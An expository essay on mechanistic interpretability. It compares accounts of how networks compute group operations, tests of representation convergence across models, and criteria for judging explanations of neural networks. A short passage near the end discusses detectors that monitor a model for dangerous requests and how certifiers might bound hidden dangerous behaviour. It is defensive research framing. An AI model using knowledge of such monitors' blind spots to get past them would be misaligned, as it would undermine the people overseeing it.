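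A description that covers more networks predicts less about each of them. "Intersect a few approximate cosets" is enough to predict that a new network will use about five frequencies, but not what happens when a researcher deletes one neuron, which depends on which frequencies the network uses and how it combines the two inputs.

### Networks that combine permutations

Clock addition is the simplest case of combining the elements of a group, a set of operations that can be carried out in sequence and undone. Shuffles also form a group, but the order in which they are combined can matter. Swapping the first two cards of A, B, C and then the last two gives B, C, A, while reversing the order of the swaps gives C, A, B. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), a network receives two rearrangements of five objects and must name the one that results from combining them. There are 120 such rearrangements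 and therefore 14,400 pairs. The network trains on some of the pairs and has to answer the others.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that networks solve this task by generalising the clock method. Mathematicians can represent each permutation by a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. On their account, the network multiplies the matrices for the two inputs, then compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. On a clock, the matrices are rotations, and the comparison gives the same cosine as before.

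*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied the same task and kind of network but reached a different conclusion. In its account, a neuron tests whether the combined permutation belongs to a coset, such as the 24 permutations that move object 2 to position 4. If it does, the neuron's inputs cancel. Otherwise, the neuron becomes active and raises the scores of the 96 answers outside the coset. Together, many such neurons leave only one candidate.

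*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, by Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Jason Gross, found both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern in every network it examined, so both groups had described the neurons correctly. But neither account explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the nonlinear step multiplies matrices, and many choices of weights fit the coset account, including some that would give wrong answers.

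Wilson Wu's team proposed a more detailed mechanism. The permutations can be represented by matrices that rearrange five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, much as turning a triangle by a third of a circle rearranges its corners. The network has at least one neuron for every ordered pair of points, so at least 25. The sum of their outputs gives each possible answer a score that depends only on how that answer differs from the right one. An ideal network of this kind that gets one input right must therefore get all 14,400 right.

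The team compared the accounts by turning each into a program, called a compact proof, and judging it by the accuracy it guaranteed and the time it took to run. Each program built an idealised network from the account, then calculated how far the real network could deviate from it. The team ran this test on 100 networks trained from different random starts.

| Method | Average accuracy guaranteed | Average time |
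|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not given |
| Five-point account and its relatives | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The new account guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%, but it guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks and nothing for about half. The team inspected the failures and found that many of those networks differed from the proposed mechanism, for instance by lacking neurons for some pairs of points. The average guarantee was 91.7% without the networks that clearly differed.

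Interventions had not settled the dispute. Stander and colleagues had changed parts of their networks and got results that fitted the coset account, but Wilson Wu's team made the same changes to a network for which that account could not be right and also got results that fitted it. The new account also solved the older puzzle of why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of the permutations much more often than another of the same size. The common one needs a set of only five points and 25 neurons, while the rarer one needs ten points and 100 neurons.

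The comparison is limited because Gross had helped to develop this kind of proof, and his team, not Stander's, converted the coset account into one. The team acknowledges that its proof may have assumed worse cases than necessary, so a guarantee of 0% shows that nobody has yet made the coset account precise enough to rule out large errors, not that the account is false. This also matters for the conjecture by McCracken and colleagues that networks trained on any group will use exact or approximate cosets. All 100 networks may share that pattern, but the most detailed mechanism anyone has verified covers fewer than half of them.

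### Similar representations in large models

Some of the structure found in clock networks also appears in language models. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that models from different families represent numbers using waves with the same dominant frequencies. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found these frequencies in transformers and in recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time. However, a simple probe could recover a number's remainder cleanly from only some of the models, so two models can share a spectrum without making the same information equally easy to use. The paper attributes the resemblance to shared training data and shared ways of splitting text into tokens, and compares it to the separate evolution of eyes in vertebrates and in relatives of the octopus.

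In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a much broader claim, the platonic representation hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as saying that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical picture of the world, despite differences in architecture, training data and type of input. If so, as models trained on photographs and models trained on text become more capable, their representations of which things are alike should match more closely.

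Neurons in different networks have no natural pairing, so researchers compare how the networks arrange the same set of inputs, or test whether one network can use another's activations, which is called stitching. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends these comparisons to models that predict the effects of actions. It uses nearest neighbours, the inputs each model places closest together, as a main measure and describes stitching as a rigorous test.

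| Measure | Procedure | Meaning of a perfect result |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual nearest neighbours | List the k inputs closest to each input in both models, and find the share that is on both lists | Every input has the same neighbours |
| Centred kernel alignment (CKA) | Tabulate the similarity of every pair of inputs in each model, then correlate the two tables | The overall arrangement is the same, apart from rotation and size |
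| Model stitching | Connect the early layers of one model to the later layers of another through a simple trained layer | The later layers work as well as before |

These measures can give different results. Suppose one model places six inputs on a line at 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21, and another places the same inputs at 0, 1, 20, 21, 10 and 11. Every input has the same nearest neighbour in both models, but the pair farthest from the first pair is the third in one model and the second in the other.

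*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) argues that two side effects of model size inflated earlier similarity scores. Wider models can get higher scores by chance. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report the best pair. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. If the scores were independent noise, the best of 144 would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 2,304 about 3.5.

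To correct for this, they shuffled one model's inputs so that these no longer matched the other's, and used the resulting scores as a baseline. CKA then mostly stopped rising with model size, but the rise in shared neighbours remained. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which things are close to each other but not necessarily on the overall arrangement.

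Two later papers dispute how much this settles. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* points out that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scope (local or global), since neighbour lists record the order of similarities and CKA uses their sizes. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that calibrating the best score over many layers can itself remove the trend in CKA. Global convergence is therefore an open question, but the evidence for shared neighbours has survived both rounds of criticism.

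Similarity can also come from the architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) examined language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found an average CKA of 0.612 after training, but 0.864 for models with random weights. The score for random weights may partly reflect the measure, since CKA can be high by chance, but a raw score of 0.6 is still not evidence that training has made models more similar. The similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input and was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed, so models can apparently represent a question similarly and then use that representation differently.

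*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that even if models did converge, they might have learned the same accidental correlations, so convergence alone would not show that they represent a single underlying reality. The paper suggests looking at how a model uses a representation in a task. An effective theory needs this too, because two networks with similar activations may still respond differently to the same intervention.

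### Whether networks form universality classes

In the Ising chain, a calculation proves that certain details disappear at larger scales. Similarity scores come without such a proof, so we can't use them to tell which differences between two models are safe to ignore. Greenspan and colleagues don't expect universality to hold for neural networks in general. They see no fundamental reason why repeated coarse-graining should lead different networks to the same fixed point. Even if fixed points exist, nobody knows how close a network must be to one to share its large-scale description, or whether further training would move the network away. A coarse description of a network may also need very many variables, whereas physical universality classes usually need only a few.

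Universality may hold in special cases, such as networks of nearly infinite width. If it held for a family of models, a small change in the data, random starting weights or architecture would not drastically change the important features or their order of importance. Greenspan and colleagues suggest testing this directly, by checking whether a description changes smoothly or abruptly under such changes.

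For networks trained on modular addition, how well a description carries over depends on its level of detail. Retraining from a new random start can change every frequency a network uses, and a small change in the strength of attention can switch its algorithm from the "pizza" to the "clock". The number of frequencies varies much less and grows slowly with the modulus. A similar test on language models would require reducing several models to simpler descriptions by the same method, so that researchers could compare the descriptions as well as the activations.

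## What to do when the tests disagree

A description of a network can pass one test and fail another. For example, a scaling law predicts a model's average loss without describing any of its internal steps. This table rates six descriptions on six criteria. Reach is how well a description carries over to other networks, and intelligibility is de Regt's requirement that people can see a theory's consequences without doing the full calculation.

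| Description | Compression | Mechanism | Prediction | Error bound | Reach | Intelligibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the weights | Poor | Good | Good | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Linear probe | Good | Poor | Partial | Poor | Poor | Partial |
| Modular addition algorithm | Good | Good | Good | Partial | Partial | Good |
| Attribution graph | Partial | Partial | Partial | Poor | Poor | Partial |
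| Scaling law | Good | Poor | Partial | Poor | Good | Good |
| Text readout of activations | Partial | Poor | Partial | Poor | Poor | Good |

Some of these ratings are matters of judgement. Simon and colleagues point out that interpretability researchers don't yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description. Weingarten explains that intelligibility depends on the person and the context, so the last column assumes a reader who knows some mathematics.

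A copy of the weights reproduces the network's steps and outputs with zero error. But it is as large as the network, describes no other network, and can only be run.

A linear probe is short, with one number for each activation in a layer. It can find information that the model contains but doesn't use, so it reveals little about mechanism. The probe for harmful intent did well on unfamiliar prompts, but it predicted the researchers' labels rather than the model's responses. Nobody has a bound on its errors for untested prompts, and its weights fit only one layer of one model. People can understand the probe's label but not the thousands of numbers behind it.

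Probes can even succeed on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning experiment in which parts of a dead salmon's brain seemed to respond to photographs of people, because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. The paper compares probes trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, an early language model, with probes trained the same way on 100 copies of BERT that had random weights. The probes on the trained model beat guessing at every layer, but a statistical test could not distinguish them from the probes on the random copies at any layer.

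The modular addition algorithm fits into a few formulas and a handful of frequencies, and anyone who knows some trigonometry can follow it. It matches the internal values of the most closely examined networks, although researchers still disagree about how some networks combine the two inputs. It predicts the networks' answers and the damage from removing a frequency. Its error bound is partial because the bound researchers could prove for one step was about ten times the actual error. Its reach is also partial because many trained networks don't fit it.

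An attribution graph is short once researchers cut its weak parts, but it relies on a transcoder with millions of features. Interventions confirm many of its links, but the correction terms and copied attention patterns leave parts of the mechanism unexplained. The graph often predicts which part of an answer an intervention will change, but is less reliable at predicting the new answer. It has no error bound and covers one prompt in one model. The researchers who developed the method found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

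A scaling law has as few as three constants and describes none of the network's internal steps. It can predict average loss very closely, but not a model's answer to a particular question. A close fit to past models doesn't limit the error on the next one. The law covers a whole family of models, though a new family needs new constants. Anyone who can read a power law can tell from a small exponent that further improvement will take a large increase in model size, data or compute.

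A text readout turns thousands of numbers into a few paragraphs, but it needs a second model as large as the one under study. The readout describes what the model represents, but not the steps that produced the representation. Edits to a readout changed a rhyme as predicted about half the time, so its rating for prediction is partial. There is no bound on how misleading its false statements might be, and each readout model works only on the network it was made for. A readout is still the easiest description to understand because it is ordinary prose.

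Different criteria would give a different table. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) judges four families of methods by whether their results are falsifiable, reproducible and useful for predicting behaviour, and none clearly meets all three. Probes come closest and clearly meet the reproducibility criterion, which sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fail.

### Conflicts between the criteria

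Only the copy of the weights has a good error bound, but it is completely unintelligible. The text readout and the scaling law are much easier to understand, but nobody can bound their errors. Mechanism and reach conflict in a similar way. The copy captures every step of one network but applies to no other, while the scaling law covers many models because it leaves out the steps.

The modular addition algorithm has no poor ratings, so these conflicts are not inevitable. But addition is an unusually simple task. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four things cannot all hold: a complex task, good performance, an interpretable explanation, and complete faithfulness to the AI's behaviour. They assume that an explanation has to be short to be interpretable, and show that, apart from small terms,

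log-perplexity + length of the explanation ≥ average complexity of the right output

Log-perplexity measures, in bits, how improbable the right outputs are under the model. The complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the input. If complexity averages 2,000 bits and the model's log-perplexity is 500 bits, a completely faithful explanation needs at least about 1,500 bits. For modular addition, one very short program produces every answer, so a short explanation can be exact.

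The theorem sets only a low minimum for the length of an explanation. A program can contain its output verbatim, so an output's complexity is never much more than its length. The minimum is therefore never much more than the length of a typical output, which for a chatbot might be a page of text. The facts a language model has memorised probably set a much higher minimum.

### Size against accuracy

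When a description cannot be both short and exact, someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, describes the options with two functions. The smallest error that a description of at most k bits can achieve is ε(k), and the smallest number of bits that keeps the error within δ is κ(δ). They describe the same curve, because

ε(k) ≤ δ exactly when k ≥ κ(δ)

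Such a curve is a Pareto frontier. A description on the frontier cannot become shorter without becoming less accurate, or more accurate without becoming longer.

The network from earlier compares two whole numbers, a and b, each from 1 to 32, and should answer yes if a is larger than b and no otherwise. It wrongly answers no for three of the 1,024 pairs.

| Description | Length | Wrong predictions |
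|---|---|---|
| Always no | 5 bits | 493 (48%) |
| Yes if a > b | 20 bits | 3 (0.3%) |
| Yes if a > b, except when b is above 28 and a = b + 1 | 35 bits | 0 |
| Table of all answers | 1,024 bits | 0 |

The table of answers is not on the frontier, because the 35-bit rule is equally accurate and much shorter. Each of the three rules is the best available at some level of accuracy, so none of them is the single correct explanation of the network. Which one to use depends on how much error is acceptable. If predictions can be wrong for 1% of pairs, 20 bits are enough, but a limit of 0.1% requires 35. Physicists make the same kind of choice when they decide how many terms of Fermi's series to keep.

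The choice also depends on how one measures error. The 20-bit rule has a small average error, but it is completely wrong about three pairs, so someone who cares about the worst case needs the 35-bit rule. Rao shows that the average error cannot exceed the worst-case error, so a guarantee about the worst case also covers the average, but not vice versa.

Rao also proves that any description significantly simpler than the shortest program that computes a network's function must be wrong for some inputs. That program can be much shorter than the list of weights. For example, ARC's hand-built network has ten weights, but subtraction describes its answers exactly.

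For a large network, nobody knows where the frontier lies. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) points out that finding a description of a certain size proves only that the smallest possible description is no larger. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) recommends exploring a range of trade-offs instead of producing a single interpretation. Its method guarantees only that no similar interpretation is better, because methods with a stronger guarantee failed to find any solution for some larger problems.

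People may also disagree about how complex an explanation is. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) divides an explanation's complexity into a structural part, which depends only on the model, and a part that grows as the explanation's concepts differ more from the reader's. A mathematician and a lawyer could therefore have different frontiers for the same network.

Adding a criterion can give us a reason to prefer a description that otherwise looks inferior. Gross and colleagues produced a proof with simplified attention that was longer than their basic sub-cubic proof and guaranteed slightly less accuracy. But it left about half as many dimensions unexplained, so someone who wanted to understand the network might still prefer it.

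### The Explanatory Virtues Framework

Philosophers of science have proposed many other criteria for explanations, and *From Observation to Insight* (2026) reports that they have not agreed on a single account. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) combines four accounts into a framework for judging mechanistic interpretability, and defines an explanatory virtue as a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true.

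The Bayesian account judges an explanation E by the probabilities it gives to observations x₁, …, xₙ. Accuracy is P(x₁, …, xₙ | E), the probability of all the observations together if E is true. Precision rewards narrow, risky predictions. Unification rewards an explanation for connecting observations, and is the average, over the observations that might occur, of

log [P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E))]

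Suppose that, according to E, two features are always active together, and each is active half the time. The probability that both are active is then 1/2, whereas multiplying their separate probabilities gives 1/4, a ratio of 2. The ratio is the same when both are inactive, so the unification is log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn also valued accuracy and broad scope, and added consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness. A fruitful explanation accounts for observations made after it was devised. Simplicity can mean few entities, few bits or a short program, and these measures can rank explanations differently.

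The physicist David Deutsch argues that a good explanation is hard to vary. In a Greek myth, winter comes when the goddess Persephone visits Hades. The myth predicts a winter every year, but it would predict the same with different gods. The modern explanation, that the Earth's axis is tilted, has no parts that are so easy to swap. It also correctly predicts that the northern and southern hemispheres have opposite seasons.

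Under the nomological account, which goes back to Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, the test of an explanation is whether it appeals to general laws. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" is a law, whereas "every member of this school board is bald" could be true only by coincidence.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the framework to judge four methods:

| Method | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
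|---|---|---|
| Clustering inputs or activations | Compresses the inputs and makes testable predictions | Identifies no causes and is often inaccurate |
| Sparse autoencoders | Balance accuracy against simplicity, with one dictionary for many inputs | Easy to vary, because some features barely affect the output and researchers can keep enlarging the dictionary |
| Circuit analysis | Identifies causes and makes claims that interventions can refute | Usually treats each circuit separately, without general laws |
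| Compact proofs | Reward both accuracy and simplicity, and usually require a causal account | Nobody knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi single out compact proofs as promising. But the comparison is uneven, because compact proofs only evaluate explanations, while the other methods also produce them. Jaburi has also co-written research on compact proofs. The ratings reflect the weight each method gives to a virtue, so a high rating doesn't mean that the method's explanations have turned out to be true.

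A complete trace of a network's computation is easy to vary, because a small change to one weight usually has little effect on performance.

### Applying the hard-to-vary test

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit increases

hv(E) = log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

Suppose a model receives 100 requests, and explanation A predicts that it will refuse whenever a "danger" feature exceeds a threshold. A takes 30 bits to state, gives each prediction a 95% chance of being right, and gets 95 of the 100 right. Each correct prediction lowers the log accuracy by 0.074 bits, and each mistake by 4.32. Explanation B adds five exceptions to A, one for each mistake. Each exception takes 7 bits, enough to identify one request out of 100.

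| Explanation | Log₂ accuracy | Complexity | hv |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −28.6 | 30 | −58.6 |
| A with one exception added | −24.4 | 37 | −61.4 |
| A without the feature (a 50% chance of refusal every time) | −100 | 5 | −105 |
| B | −7.4 | 65 | −72.4 |
| B with one exception removed | −11.6 | 58 | −69.6 |

Both edits to A lower its score, so A passes as far as these edits go. B fails, because removing any of its exceptions raises the score. A and B make the same predictions for new requests, so testing them on new data could not have shown which was better.

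A might still fail if someone thought of a better edit. Suppose four of the five requests it gets wrong ask for fiction, and none of the other requests do. Adding a 12-bit clause about fiction would then correct all four mistakes and raise A's score from −58.6 to −53.6.

The formula is also description length with the sign reversed. An explanation is therefore hard to vary in this sense exactly when no small edit can reduce its description length, so the test gives no evidence independent of compression.

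Two explanations can also be equally simple. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network in which two nodes each copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only one of the nodes reproduces every output, and the two possible one-node circuits are equally simple. The paper breaks the tie by also testing what each circuit predicts when a node is forced to 1. Forcing either node to 1 makes the output 1 whatever the input, and only a circuit with both nodes predicts this in both cases.

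### Whether one criterion should come first

*From Approximation to Emergence* requires an explanation to be faithful, legible and useful beyond the examples researchers used to find it, and calls faithfulness "non-negotiable". Suzuki and Wang advise giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for an application. These positions are compatible if an explanation can be faithful to the part it covers, though which part matters still depends on what someone wants to do.

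For someone monitoring a model, prediction should come first. Suppose a company receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A detector that catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest produces about 1,000 false alarms a day. Whether the staff can cope depends on those two rates, not on whether the model uses the information that the detector reads.

Someone repairing a model needs to know the mechanism, because a good predictor may not show what to change. *From Observation to Insight* cites a classic example from philosophy: given the angle of the sun, one can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the flagpole's height, or the height from the shadow, but only the height explains the shadow. An engineer who deletes the information that a probe reads may likewise remove an effect of the problem rather than its cause.

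The best case for putting error bounds first is that someone certifying a model has to consider inputs nobody has tried. Greenspan and colleagues object that current tools are designed for accurate reconstruction or human interpretability and come with no guarantee about what they miss. They argue that even a weak or conjectural separation of scales could help limit how far dangerous behaviour can hide in small-scale detail. But a valid bound may be too loose to use, and a certifier would then have to refuse the certificate or rely on weaker evidence.

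Ayonrinde and Jaburi rank simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary above the other virtues of an explanation. This ranking suits scientists who want explanations that lead to new discoveries, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that people with other goals may weigh the virtues differently.

### Whether any result could count as success

If the right criterion depends on the purpose, a researcher whose description fails a test can claim to have had a different purpose. For example, they could say that an attribution graph that predicts interventions badly was only meant to be intelligible. Even a worthless description might pass some test by luck. If it has a 5% chance of passing each of six independent tests, it has a 26% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.95⁶).

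*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that there is no single correct explanation of a network, but denies that all explanations are equally good. Researchers have to specify which questions an explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure error. Once they have done so, it is a matter of fact which explanations have the smallest error. These requirements apply even if each network has one ideal explanation, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold, because anyone looking for that explanation also needs evidence that rules out its rivals.

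The paper acknowledges that researchers could choose questions that favour an explanation they already like, and asks only that they report their choice. Reporting the choice is not enough if they can run six tests and report only the one that went well. For a similar reason, psychologists began to register their analyses before seeing the results. If interpretability researchers fixed the purpose, the test and the error budget beforehand, a worthless description would have a 5% chance of passing, instead of a 26% chance of passing at least one of six tests.

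A researcher could still announce an error budget that is far too generous. With a budget of 50%, "always no" counts as a good description of the network that compares two numbers. But announcing the budget in advance lets other people check whether it suits the stated purpose. They can also ask for a comparison with networks that have random weights. If a method scores higher on the trained network than on each of 20 random ones, the probability of that happening by chance is at most 1 in 21, just under the usual 5% threshold.

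Asking only easy questions can also make it harder to choose between explanations. If at least one explanation answers all the original questions perfectly, dropping some of them never reduces the number of explanations that fit, and may increase it. A researcher who drops the difficult questions may therefore have an explanation with a perfect score, but several incompatible explanations may score just as well.

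These rules would be too strict for exploratory research, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts. Researchers can set an error budget only once they have discovered something and turned it into a claim about how the network works, which they can then test on new data.
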